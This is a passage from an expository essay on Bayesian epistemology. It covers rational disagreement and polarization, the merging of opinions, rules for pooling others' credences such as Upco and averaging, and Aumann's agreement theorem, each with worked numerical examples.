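Suppose the viewers all think that Mr N is either an honest reporter, who never calls a safe drug unsafe, or a scaremonger, who calls every drug unsafe. The figures of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.99 are then their probabilities that he is a scaremonger. If they find another drug that he did not call unsafe, they will know he is honest, and all three will become certain that the drug in his television claim is unsafe. If they instead find a safe drug that he called unsafe, they will know he is a scaremonger, whose claims are no evidence, and return to their priors of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Mr A and Mr C will then agree again, and Mr A and Mr B will be as far apart as they were at the start.

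But the three figures could also mean that Mr A is certain Mr N wrongly denounces exactly one safe drug in a hundred. His response to the broadcast would be the same, but nothing in Mr N's record could then change Mr A's opinion of him. If Mr N denounced ten safe drugs in a row, Mr A would attribute it to extraordinary bad luck.

Jaynes used differences in trust to explain why scientists usually settle their disputes sooner than voters do. In a passage quoted in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009), he says that scientists believe one another's reports because an experiment turns out to have been wrong only about once in a decade. That surely overstates how reliable experiments are, but his explanation requires only that scientists trust their colleagues much more than voters trust politicians.

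### Changing places and moving in opposite directions

The same claim can also reverse which of two people is more confident that the drug is safe. Suppose a fourth viewer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is safe and shares Mr C's opinion of Mr N. Mr A starts out more confident than this viewer but ends at 0.083, while the viewer ends just below 0.5. *Queer uses for probability theory* gives the general condition in a solution to one of Jaynes's exercises. The order reverses if the two people's likelihood ratios differ by a larger factor than their prior odds do, in the direction that favours the person who started out less confident. Here the likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 99 and the prior odds by a factor of 9.

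Every viewer so far has become less confident that the drug is safe, if only slightly. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that evidence moves two people in opposite directions exactly when one person's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1. Distrust alone cannot make a viewer more confident that the drug is safe, since at most it makes the claim worthless as evidence. The viewer would have to think Mr N more likely to make the claim if the drug were safe than if it were not, perhaps because they believe he owns shares in a rival company and attacks only drugs good enough to threaten it.

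Jaynes suggests that a report can make a hearer doubt an event more if the hearer already thought deception more probable than the event. A reader of the blog post objects that even a deceitful person is slightly more likely to claim something if it is true. The objection seems right unless the hearer has a special reason to expect otherwise.

Jaynes's example of extrasensory perception (ESP) shows that the same evidence can move two people in the same direction and still leave them much further apart. A Mrs Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when chance would give about 7,420. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* describes two hypothetical people who hear of this result. One, a sceptic, had given ESP a probability of one in a million and a faulty or fraudulent experiment 10 per cent. The other had given them 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The score practically rules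 out chance, and if ESP and a bad experiment would explain it equally well, the ratio between each person's probabilities for the two stays the same. The sceptic's probability for ESP therefore rises to one in 100,000, and the other person's rises to 80 per cent.

Two people's probabilities can move in opposite directions even when neither person distrusts anybody. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person gives a claim G probability 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Both will see a toss of a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. Before the toss, both give probability exactly 1/2 to the claim that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, this second claim is true exactly when G is, so one person's probability for it drops to 0.1 and the other's rises to 0.9. They now disagree about the second claim as much as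 they disagree about G. Nielsen and Stewart also give a case in which shared evidence increases the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any claim, from 7/24 to 1/3.

### Polarization on several issues at once

Psychologists usually call it *polarization* when the same evidence drives people further apart. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies about whether it deters crime. Both sides became more convinced of their original views. Two psychologists later wrote that no imaginable standard of good reasoning would permit this.

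Their view has some merit if the disagreement involves only one question. When two people agree about how probable the evidence is under each of two possible answers, they have the same likelihood ratio, so their probabilities must move in the same direction. The economists Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff extended this result to questions with any finite number of ordered answers. If two people agree how probable the evidence is under each answer, the same evidence cannot shift one person's probabilities towards the low end of the scale and the other's towards the high end.

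Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that the result fails for people who have several questions in mind. Suppose that two people are unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy would be best, and that each policy is either liberal or conservative:

| Best policies | Leans liberal, before | Leans liberal, after | Leans conservative, before | Leans conservative, after |
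|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Mixed (two ways) | 1/4 each | 0 | 1/4 each | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

They learn only that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative. The person who leans liberal raises the probability that the liberal policy is best on each issue from 5/8 to 3/4, while the other person lowers it from 3/8 to 1/4. They now disagree more on both issues, and further evidence will not bring them together if it is equally probable under the two remaining outcomes. Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two positions on each, this is essentially the only kind of evidence that can permanently polarize people on both issues.

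This divergence has limits. Both people in the example have doubled their probability that the conservative policy is best on both issues. Danenberg proves that when such combinations also count as claims, shared evidence can never push two people in opposite directions on every claim that favours one end of the scale. A survey that found people diverging on all the combinations as well as on each issue would therefore be harder to reconcile with conditionalization.

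These examples show that polarization can be rational. They do not show that the people in the death penalty experiment reasoned well, because nobody measured how likely those people had thought such studies would be if the death penalty worked, or how likely if it did not.

### Blackwell and Dubins's theorem

People might still expect to agree if they could go on sharing evidence for ever. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem of 1962 on the *merging of opinions* gives a condition under which they do. Let P and Q be two people's priors over everything that might happen in an endless series of observations. After the first n observations, x₁ to xₙ, let dₙ be the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A in the series:

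dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|,

where "sup" means the least number that no gap exceeds. Then

if P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0 for every event A, then Q(dₙ → 0) = 1.

Suppose the person with prior P gives positive probability to every event that the person with prior Q does. Then the person with prior Q gives probability 1 to their coming to agree about everything still to be observed.

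Mathematicians call this condition the *absolute continuity* of Q with respect to P. Like Cromwell's rule, it limits which events P may give probability zero, but it allows zero for any event that Q also gives zero. If the condition holds in both directions, the two people give zero to exactly the same events, however many there are, and both are certain that their opinions will merge.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, gives a proof based on the ratio of the first person's probability for the observations so far to the second person's. When absolute continuity holds, the person with prior Q is certain that this ratio will converge to a positive number. Each new run of observations multiplies the ratio by the first person's current probability for that run divided by the second's. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, these two probabilities must be nearly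 equal, so the two people make nearly the same predictions.

### A bias that Walter has ruled out

Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Ruth thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 30 or 75 per cent. Walter has a feeling that it is 30 per cent, and gives probability zero to anything else.

They watch 20 tosses, and 15 land heads. Each head is 2.5 times as probable with the 75 per cent coin as with the 30 per cent one, and each tail is 5/14 times as probable. Ruth's odds on the 75 per cent coin are therefore 2.5¹⁵ × (5/14)⁵, or about 5,400 to 1, and her probability that the next toss will land heads is almost 0.75. Walter's is still 0.30. The gap of 0.45 will remain however many tosses they watch.

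Walter did not expect this. Ruth's prior gives positive probability to everything that his does, so by the theorem he was certain that their probabilities would merge. He expected the tosses to move her to 30 per cent. Ruth gave merging and permanent disagreement a probability of 1/2 each. The largest gap between their probabilities, dₙ, equals Ruth's current probability that the coin is the 75 per cent one. It starts at 1/2, and Ruth is certain that it will converge to either 0 or 1.

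Nielsen and Stewart prove a general result of this kind, the Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Under a weaker assumption than absolute continuity, a person must be certain that shared evidence will eventually lead to either agreement or polarization. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so a theorem that guarantees merging needs some condition like it.

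Walter was certain that merging would happen, and he was wrong. The theorem allows this because its conclusion concerns only what people are sure will happen by their own probabilities. The philosopher Clark Glymour similarly complained that a related theorem proves only that people who conditionalize are certain they will converge on the truth, not that they will.

Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rational people ought to satisfy absolute continuity, because it is unclear whose probabilities a person's own should be absolutely continuous with. The condition is also a poor measure of how deeply two people disagree. It fails if one person gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold if one gives the event 0.99 and the other 0.01. Earman considered the idea that agreement about which events have probability zero helps to define a scientific community.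 Absolute continuity would then hold within scientific communities by definition, but it would remain unclear how many real groups of researchers are communities in this sense.

### A grain of truth

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied how players learn to predict one another in repeated games, made use of a condition that is easier to picture. One person's prior P contains a *grain of truth* about another distribution Q if P is a mixture that gives Q some positive weight ε:

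P = εQ + (1 − ε)P′.

Then P(A) is at least ε times Q(A), so P gives a positive probability to every event that Q does. The grain of truth condition therefore implies absolute continuity, and is the stricter of the two. Ruth's prior contains a grain of Walter's, with a weight of one half, but his contains no grain of hers.

If Q describes how the coin really behaves, a person's prior contains a grain of truth when it gives positive probability to the coin's exact bias. Ruth's prior does, and so does any prior that gives positive probability to each bias on a finite list that includes the right one. But many people would rather spread their credence smoothly over every number between 0 and 1. As QuantEcon points out, this gives probability zero to the bias being exactly 0.65. If the bias is 0.65, these people will always give probability zero to the true claim that the long-run share of heads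 is exactly 0.65, so their probabilities for the whole future will never merge with the true ones.

This zero does much less harm than Walter's, because their probability for heads on the next toss still converges to 0.65. Kalai and Lehrer also studied a weaker kind of merging that requires agreement only about the near future. Absolute continuity is sufficient for this kind of merging but not necessary.

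### How slowly people merge

The theorem doesn't specify how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. After k heads in n tosses, the sceptic gives heads on the next toss a probability of (1 + k)/(9 + n), and the optimist gives it (8 + k)/(9 + n), so they begin at 1/9 and 8/9. Neither rules out any range of biases, and both give probability zero to the same events.

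After 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65, the sceptic's and the optimist's probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but they still differ by 0.23 on at least one claim about the long-run share of heads. By QuantEcon's approximation, this larger gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 tosses. When QuantEcon instead drew the coin's bias at random from the sceptic's prior, the average gap was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. It closed most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had given such coins very little probability.

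### Agreeing about the reports but not about the drug

Merging concerns what people will observe, but they may care about something else. Suppose Mr N has a weekly programme on which he reports a trial of the drug as favourable or unfavourable. If he is honest, 80 per cent of his reports will be unfavourable when the drug is unsafe, and 20 per cent when it is safe. If he is dishonest, he reverses every result. Mr A puts the chance that Mr N is dishonest at 1 per cent, and Mr C puts it at 99 per cent. Both still begin with a probability of 0.9 that the drug is safe.

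Year after year, 80 per cent of the reports are unfavourable. Either the drug is unsafe and Mr N is honest, or it is safe and he is dishonest. Mr A's priors for these were 0.099 and 0.009, so he ends with a probability of 1/12 that the drug is safe. Mr C's were 0.001 and 0.891, so he ends with 891/892. No further reports will change this, because every report is equally probable under both explanations. The two men will always disagree about the drug, although they agree that 80 per cent of future reports will be unfavourable. Neither man gave probability zero to any combination of a safe or unsafe drug with an honest or dishonest Mr N.

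Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that much smaller doubts about the meaning of evidence can have a similar effect. They start with any case in which two people come to agree because both know exactly how often each signal occurs under each answer. They then add doubts about those frequencies. Even if the doubts must be extremely small, they can be chosen so that each person is almost certain of learning the truth, and also almost certain that the two will end up with very different beliefs.

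This is possible because, after endless signals, each person knows the exact long-run frequency, and their conclusions depend on how probable each had thought that frequency under each answer. Two people may both have expected a frequency close to 80 per cent if the drug was unsafe, but may judge very differently how much a frequency of exactly 79 per cent favours that answer. Their opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate. Whether people end up agreeing depends on the form of their doubts. In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues work through, they do if the probability of an error shrinks exponentially or faster as the error gets larger, as it does under exponential and normal distributions, but not if it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to some fixed power of the error's size.

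Expectations also explain why a person might reasonably doubt what a signal means. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work, and is impressed by a candidate with five papers in it. If the candidate had 2,000 papers in it, the president would start to doubt that description of the journal.

People who share a prior can still come to disagree when the evidence does not simply rule out outcomes. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which a scientific panel tells two policymakers that the correct probabilities for three outcomes are on one of two lists. Each policymaker adopts the list closer to their shared prior, but they measure closeness differently and so choose different lists. If they had instead learned that one outcome had not occurred, both would have changed their probabilities in the same way. If they had given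 probabilities in advance to everything the panel might say, they could also have conditionalized on its report, and with a common prior over those reports they would still have agreed.

Mr A and Mr C could end their dispute with evidence from another source. Suppose they both accept that a laboratory's tests give the right verdict nine times in ten, whether the drug is safe or not, and that the tests err independently of one another and of Mr N. Each verdict of "unsafe" then divides the odds that the drug is safe by 9. After four such verdicts, Mr C's probability that it is safe falls from 99.9 per cent to about 12 per cent, and after six it is below 1 per cent.

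## Two doctors who compare how sure they are

The television viewers all heard what Mr N said, but people often learn only how confident somebody else is, not why. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, discuss an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor works out what dose of a drug to give a patient. She knows she sometimes makes mistakes, so she gives her answer a credence of 0.97. An equally qualified colleague works out the dose separately and gives the same answer a credence of 0.96.

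The colleague is slightly less sure than she is, but he has confirmed her answer. She was unlikely to have made a mistake, and it is much less likely that they both made mistakes and arrived at the same wrong dose. Both should therefore become more confident than either was before. Easwaran and colleagues call this *synergy*.

They propose a simple rule called *Upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". If one person gives a claim probability p and another gives it q, both should move to

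pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

For the doctors, the formula gives 0.9312/0.9324, or about 0.9987. In terms of odds, the rule is to multiply. Her odds are 97 to 3 and his are 24 to 1, so their new odds are 776 to 1. The logician George Boole published the formula in 1857, in an article on testimony.

### Treating a credence as evidence

The doctor has learned that her colleague's credence is q, so she should conditionalize on that fact:

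posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × P(he reports q | the dose is right) / P(he reports q | the dose is wrong).

Few people have such probabilities ready for every number a colleague might report. Upco assumes that the chance of his reporting q is proportional to q if the dose is right and to 1 − q if it is wrong, with the same constant in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then q/(1 − q), which is his odds that the dose is right.

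Suppose he rounds his credence to the nearest tenth. The chance that he reports 0.9 could then be 9/55 if the dose is right and 1/55 if it is wrong. These figures would make complete certainty his most likely report when the dose is right, which is odd for a cautious man, but only the ratio of the two chances matters. Multiplying both by any positive function of q, such as one that makes reports near 0.5 the most common, leaves that ratio unchanged. In effect, the assumption is that someone who started at even odds would adopt his credence on hearing it.

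*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) describes a case in which the assumption holds exactly. An urn contains 25 white and 25 black marbles, one of them invisibly marked. Somebody puts the marked marble in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to Ivy. She sees seven white marbles, so her credence that the marked one is white is 0.7. Somebody then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh random draw and shows the jar to Zack, who also sees seven white marbles. A third person who hears only the two credences can work out what each saw. A jar with seven white marbles is 7/3 times as probable if the marked marble is white as if it is black, so the two jars together give odds of 49 to 9 that it is white, a probability of 0.84.

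### Dividing out a shared prior

The marked marble was equally likely to be white or black at the start. If two people share a prior r that is not even, both of their credences already include it, and multiplying their odds would count it twice. The remedy is to divide by the prior odds once:

pq(1 − r) / [pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r].

If both doctors began at 0.9, they should end at about 0.989 instead of 0.9987. If they began at 0.99, each had found some reason to doubt the dose, so they should end at 0.89, lower than either doctor's own credence.

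*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2010) gives another example of how much the prior matters. Two people each give a claim a probability of 0.75. Their combined probability should be 0.9 if they both began at 0.5, 0.75 if they began at 0.75, and 0.5 if they began at 0.9. A higher prior leads to a lower result because, if the final credences stay the same, it means that each person's evidence did less to support the claim.

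### Dietrich's result

Dietrich proved that a group can combine everything its members know without anyone describing their evidence. Suppose each person has conditionalized on some private evidence. By the odds form of conditionalization, the likelihood ratio of that evidence is the person's posterior odds divided by their prior odds. Anyone who knows both numbers therefore knows how strongly the evidence supports the claim, even if they have no idea what it was. If two people's pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so with a shared prior

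odds on all the evidence = prior odds × (first person's odds / prior odds) × (second person's odds / prior odds).

This is Upco with the shared prior divided out. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, accordingly describe Upco as a way of adding another person's evidence to one's own. In their main example, two people begin by spreading their credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Each then tosses it 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Their credences in a bias b are now proportional to

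b⁵(1 − b)¹⁵ and b¹⁵(1 − b)⁵.

The product is b²⁰(1 − b)²⁰, which either of them would have reached after seeing all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads. Averaging produces a curve with two humps, one near each person's original estimate, and a dip at 1/2, the value the combined evidence best supports.

Dietrich's result requires the people to agree on how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, and the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent given each hypothesis. Hypotheses about a coin's bias satisfy both conditions, but claims about the next toss do not. If two people each get 15 heads in 20 tosses of their own, each gives the next toss a probability of 16/22, or 0.73, of landing heads. Somebody who had seen all 40 tosses would say 31/42, or 0.74. Upco applied to the next toss gives 0.88, which is far too high. The two sets of tosses both depend on the bias, which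 the next toss does not determine, so they are not independent conditional on how that toss lands.

People may also not know each other's priors. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplying the two posteriors then gives the same result as multiplying the two priors and conditionalizing that combination on all the evidence. They think this makes sense if the other person's prior reflects some insight with the force of evidence. For example, a hunch might count as much as having seen one toss land tails, but if it has no such value, multiplying the posteriors is a mistake.

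Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz defend the uniqueness thesis, which says that there is only one right way to interpret evidence. They argue that people encourage one another to be rational because it lets them share the work of gathering evidence, and that this works only if the thesis is true. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that a hearer needs to know the speaker's prior but does not need to share it. This seems right, although a single rational prior that everyone could identify would save people from having to ask about each other's priors.

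### Averaging

The obvious alternative to Upco is to average the two probabilities. Both doctors would then move to 0.965, so the first would become less confident because a colleague agreed with her.

Philosophers often take averaging to follow from the *Equal Weight View*, which holds that people should give an equally competent person's opinion the same weight as their own. Easwaran and colleagues reply that equal weight requires only that swapping the two people's credences not change the result, and Upco meets this condition too. If one person says 0.8 and the other says 0.2, averaging and Upco both give 0.5. Writers on disagreement often choose such symmetrical examples, which has probably made averaging seem more natural than it is.

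Averaging can also make the order of conversations matter. Suppose someone whose probability is 0.3 meets a person at 0.5 and then one at 0.8. Averaging each time takes her to 0.4 and then 0.6, but in the opposite order she ends at 0.525. With Upco she ends at 0.63 either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that Upco is the only standard rule for which the order never matters, if people revise their other opinions by holding fixed their probabilities given the claim and given its negation.

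A theorem that Philip Dawid and colleagues proved in 1995 is a stronger argument against averaging. Suppose a person would adopt either of two experts' credences after hearing only that one, and would average the two if they differed. That person must be certain that the experts will never differ. Upco with the shared prior divided out avoids this problem. Two experts who have each tossed a coin in private may well report different credences, and a listener who shared their prior can defer to either expert alone and still combine both credences by Upco.

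### The die again

After looking at different sides of the die, Alice gave 1, 2, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, and Bob did the same for 2, 3, 4 and 5. When there are more than two outcomes, Upco multiplies the two people's credences in each outcome and rescales the products to sum to 1. Both people began with 1/6 for every number, so dividing out the prior would not change the result.

| Number on top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
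|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Upco | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Averaging leaves a probability of 1/8 on 6, although Bob has seen that 6 is impossible, and half of the total probability on numbers that one of them has ruled out. Upco gives those numbers probability zero and gives 1/2 each to 2 and 5, as Alice and Bob would if they told each other what they saw. If the die were a standard Western one, the top would have to be 2. Upco would still give 2 a probability of only 1/2, because it doesn't account for the dependence between the north and east faces of such a die once the top is fixed.

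Averaging does better than Upco if somebody has made a mistake. Suppose again that Alice misread the north face and the number on top is really 4. Averaging gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/8, and Upco gives it zero. In general, Upco rules out any outcome that at least one person has ruled out, whereas averaging does so only if everybody has.

Alice and Bob can better protect against misreading by allowing for it themselves. If each assigns a probability of 0.005 to each of the two numbers they now exclude and divides the rest equally among the other four, Upco gives 2 and 5 about 48 per cent each and the remaining numbers about 1 per cent each. They can then still come to believe that the number is 4 if further evidence favours it.

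### Zero against one

Suppose one doctor gives probability 1 to the claim about the dose and the other gives it 0. Upco then yields 0/0, which is undefined. Under Upco's assumption about likelihoods, nobody gives 0 to a true claim or 1 to a false one, so these two reports could never occur together. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that the rule works only if there is at least one hypothesis that both people give positive probability, which is the overlap test for compatible credences. When the rule fails, therefore, at least one person has given probability zero to what is actually the case.

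If we replace 0 and 1 with numbers very close to them, the answer depends on how close each person is to certainty, as it did for Tom's two conflicting sources. Easwaran and colleagues observe that if everyone is equally close, opposing reports cancel, and six 1s against five 0s count as a single 1. But reports of 0 and 1 don't include how close each doctor is to certainty, so the doctors have to go back to their calculations.

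Averaging always produces an answer, which is a drawback in this situation. It gives a probability of 1/2 that the dose is right, as if the doctors had no idea. In the die example, Charlie's mistaken report left no number that all three people considered possible. Upco gives no answer in that case, but averaging gives each number 1/6, as if nobody had looked at the die.

### Evidence counted twice

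Upco goes wrong when people have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80 per cent of the time. If each gives a sunny Saturday a probability of 0.8 for that reason alone, multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. They should stay at 0.8, and dividing out the shared prior keeps them there.

This works only if people know what evidence they share. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe somebody who is 70 per cent sure, based on polls, that a party will win a majority. She meets a rational person who is 80 per cent sure. If he has seen her polls and some others, she should move to 80 per cent. If he has seen entirely different polls and both began at even odds, Upco takes her to about 90 per cent.

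Several members of a group may share evidence that the others lack. Dietrich's example is a jury in which one juror heard the first witness, another heard the second, and a third heard both. A single prior cannot correct for this overlap. Dietrich shows that the group can still combine its evidence exactly if the jurors who heard the same witness also state the credence they would have based on their shared evidence alone. But this soon becomes impractical as the group grows, because n people form 2ⁿ − 1 subgroups, counting single members and the whole group.

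Weatherson offers an approximation for a listener who knows only how much of two experts' evidence overlaps. It combines Upco's answer with the *geometric average* of the experts' odds, which is the square root of their product. The geometric average gets a weight equal to the proportion of evidence the experts share, and Upco's answer gets the rest. If Ivy and Zack both say 0.7 and share half their evidence, the result is about 0.77. In the model with marbles, the approximation is close to the exact values.

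### How the possibilities are divided

Suppose someone has no idea when a colleague's birthday is, and a friend says it is either 8 April or 9 April, with equal probability. If the listener applies Upco to all 365 days, they correctly give each of those two dates a credence of 1/2. If they apply it only to whether the birthday is on 8 April, the friend's credence of 1/2 counts as no evidence, and the listener's credence stays at 1/365.

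Dividing out the shared prior of 1/365 solves this problem, because even the question about 8 April alone then gets the answer 1/2. But it does not help with the next toss of a coin, where the prior is already 1/2. Easwaran and colleagues advise applying the rule to the possibilities that the other person's evidence bears on directly, and calculating the other probabilities from those. For the coin, that means applying the rule to its possible biases.

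A less detailed list of possibilities is sometimes better. A hiker who sees a distant tree gives beech 0.6, elm 0.1, fir 0.1 and spruce 0.2. Her companion gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, but can tell only broadleaved trees from conifers. If the hiker applied Upco to all four species, fir would become more probable than spruce because of her companion's preference for fir, which reflects no knowledge. She should apply it only to whether the tree is a conifer, and keep her own opinion of how much more probable spruce is than fir. This is sensible advice, but it requires her to know what her companion can tell apart, which she cannot learn from the four numbers.

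### Credences from poor reasoning

A colleague's 0.96 means little if he is nearly always that confident. A doctor who uses Upco applies his odds without adjusting for this, whereas one who conditionalizes must consider how often the colleague would report 0.96 when the dose is right and when it is wrong.

Easwaran and colleagues adjust the rule for known faults. If a basketball fan is too optimistic about his team, a listener can treat 0.6 from him as neutral by dividing his odds by 1.5. If a film critic's praise is a sign of a bad film, the listener can invert the critic's odds. The listener can also give someone more or less weight by raising their odds to a power. But if she starts at even odds and hears 0.8 from someone with a weight of 2, she moves to 0.94, which strangely makes her more confident than the person she is relying on.

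None of these adjustments can correct a zero, because they all leave zero odds at zero. Walter gave the ace of hearts probability zero because of a feeling. If Tom used Upco on Walter's credence, he would become certain that the card was not the ace of hearts, however little weight he gave Walter. Upco assumes that nobody gives zero to a true claim, which is false of Walter. Walter would have had the feeling whatever the card was, so conditionalizing on his report leaves Tom at 1/52.

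Easwaran and colleagues accept conditionalization as the correct standard and offer Upco only as a shortcut. Each adjustment makes Upco less of a shortcut, because the listener needs a judgement about the speaker as well as the speaker's probability.

### Peers who may have erred

The case for averaging is strongest when two people have the same evidence and disagree about what it supports. Dietrich, who rejects averaging for people with different information, thinks it is more suitable in this case. If everyone in a group has the same information and gives a claim a probability of 70 per cent, the group has good reason to stay at 70 per cent.

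Easwaran and colleagues argue that agreement can still be informative in such cases. They adapt another of Christensen's examples, in which two meteorologists study the same data. Suppose each is certain that the data support a probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4, and is 75 per cent sure of having picked the right one. A meteorologist who favours 0.6 then gives rain a probability of 0.55, and one who favours 0.4 gives it 0.45. If they disagree, both should move to 0.5, as averaging recommends. If both say 0.55, each should become 90 per cent sure that the data support 0.6, and so give rain 0.58. Applying Upco directly to their probabilities of rain would give 0.60. Dietrich's group should stay at 70 per cent only if its members are certain how strongly their information supports the claim.

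The doctors may both have read the same notes about the patient, in which case the colleague's calculation adds no new medical evidence. As with witnesses, it matters whether their mistakes are independent, and an error in the notes could mislead them both.

Averaging is exactly right in one situation. Suppose a listener knows that exactly one of two meteorologists has made a mistake, and after hearing their credences she still thinks each is equally likely to be the reliable one. She would adopt the reliable one's credence if she knew whose it was. Her probability for rain should then be the average of the two credences.

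But the credences often give some clue about whom to trust. In another of Weatherson's models, one expert sees a jar of 20 marbles, including the marked one. Somebody then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the rest to the other expert, who is therefore better informed. A listener who hears credences of 0.5 and 0.8, without knowing which expert gave which, should move to about 0.80, well above the average of 0.65. The better-informed expert is more likely to have moved far from the prior, so the listener should probably follow the stronger opinion.

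## Two coin tossers who tell each other their probabilities

The doctors each stated a credence once. People can also keep talking, each revising their credence after hearing the other's and then stating the new one. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior cannot end such an exchange with different credences if it makes their credences common knowledge. He illustrated the theorem with a coin.

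Alice and Bob know nothing about the coin and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, a person who has seen h heads in n tosses gives heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each tosses the coin once in private. Alice gets heads and says 2/3, while Bob gets tails and says 1/3. Each knows that the other tossed once, so each can work out from the other's number how that toss landed. Both now know of one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2.

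They have not simply split the difference. If both tosses had landed heads, both people would have said 2/3 and then moved to 3/4.

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each make four tosses, and Alice gets three heads while Bob gets one. Their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other made. A credence of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss, three in four or five in seven. Aumann remarks that each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses, and that it is not clear that hearing each other's credences would make them agree at once.

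They may need a second exchange. Suppose both know that each of them was equally likely to get one toss or four, whatever the other got. When Alice hears 1/3, her odds that Bob made only one toss become 21 to 8. If he did, there have been three heads and two tails altogether, and the probability that the next toss lands heads is 4/7. If he made four, there have been four heads and four tails, and the probability is 1/2. Weighting these possibilities by their odds, Alice moves to 16/29, or about 0.55. Bob moves to 13/29, or about 0.45. If Alice had made only one toss, she would have moved to about 0.48, so Bob can tell from her 0.55 that she made four. She can tell the same about him, and both move to 1/2.

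### Common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, Collins uses a well-known puzzle to show how much common knowledge adds when both people already know the fact.

Three children sit in a circle, each wearing a red hat. Each knows that her own hat is red or white, but can see only the other two hats. A teacher asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their own hats, and all say no. The teacher then announces that at least one hat is red, which all three could already see, and asks again. The first two children say no, but the third says that her hat is red. She reasons that if the second and third hats had both been white, the first child would have known that her own was red. Since she didn't, at least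 one of those two hats is red. If the third hat had been white, the second child would then have known that her own was red, but she also said no.

Before the announcement, each child knew there was a red hat and knew the other two knew it. But the first child could not be sure that the second knew that the third knew it. The announcement made the fact common knowledge, and the third child's reasoning depends on that.

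Aumann defined the idea using *information partitions*. A person's partition divides the outcomes into cells that do not overlap, and the person learns only which cell contains the outcome that occurs. Ruth, who glimpsed the colour of a card, had one cell for the red cards and another for the black. Tom, who saw nothing, had a single cell containing all 52.

Collins pictures the outcomes as points in a field, with red fences round one person's cells and blue fences round the other's. A walker who starts at the actual outcome and crosses no red fence can reach every point that the first person considers possible. If the walker then crosses red fences but no blue ones, they can reach every point that the first person thinks the second may consider possible. By continuing to switch colours, the walker can get past any fence except where a red one and a blue one coincide. A claim is common knowledge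 exactly when it is true at every point inside those double fences.

### Aumann's theorem

Suppose two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives a claim A probability q₁ and the other gives it probability q₂. The theorem is that q₁ = q₂.

To prove it, let M be the area inside the double fences round the actual outcome. M consists of whole cells of the first person's partition, which we can call C₁, C₂ and so on. Her credence is common knowledge, so she would give A the same probability, q₁, in every one of these cells. For each cell Cⱼ, therefore,

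P(A and Cⱼ) = q₁ × P(Cⱼ).

Adding these equations together for all the cells in M gives

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M).

M also consists of whole cells of the second person's partition, so the same steps give P(A and M) = q₂ × P(M). Since P(M) is above zero, q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once one has the right framework. The result is still surprising, because the two people may have completely different kinds of evidence and need not know each other's.

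The proof assumes that the two people have the same prior, as Harsanyi thought people with the same information should, and that this prior gives every cell a positive probability. It also assumes that both people conditionalize, that they learn only truths, and that each person's cells do not overlap. Finally, it assumes that all of this is common knowledge. Aumann argued that assuming common knowledge of the partitions does not make the result less general, because a full description of an outcome includes what each person learns in it.

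Collins points out that the same proof also works for expected values. This leads to a theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey. If two people have already divided their goods efficiently, new private information cannot make it common knowledge that both want to trade.

### Four cards

The theorem fails if each person merely knows the other's credence. In an example adapted from Aumann, somebody draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ruth learns only whether the number is higher than 2, and Tom learns only whether it is 4. The card is the 1, and they consider the claim that it is either the 1 or the 4.

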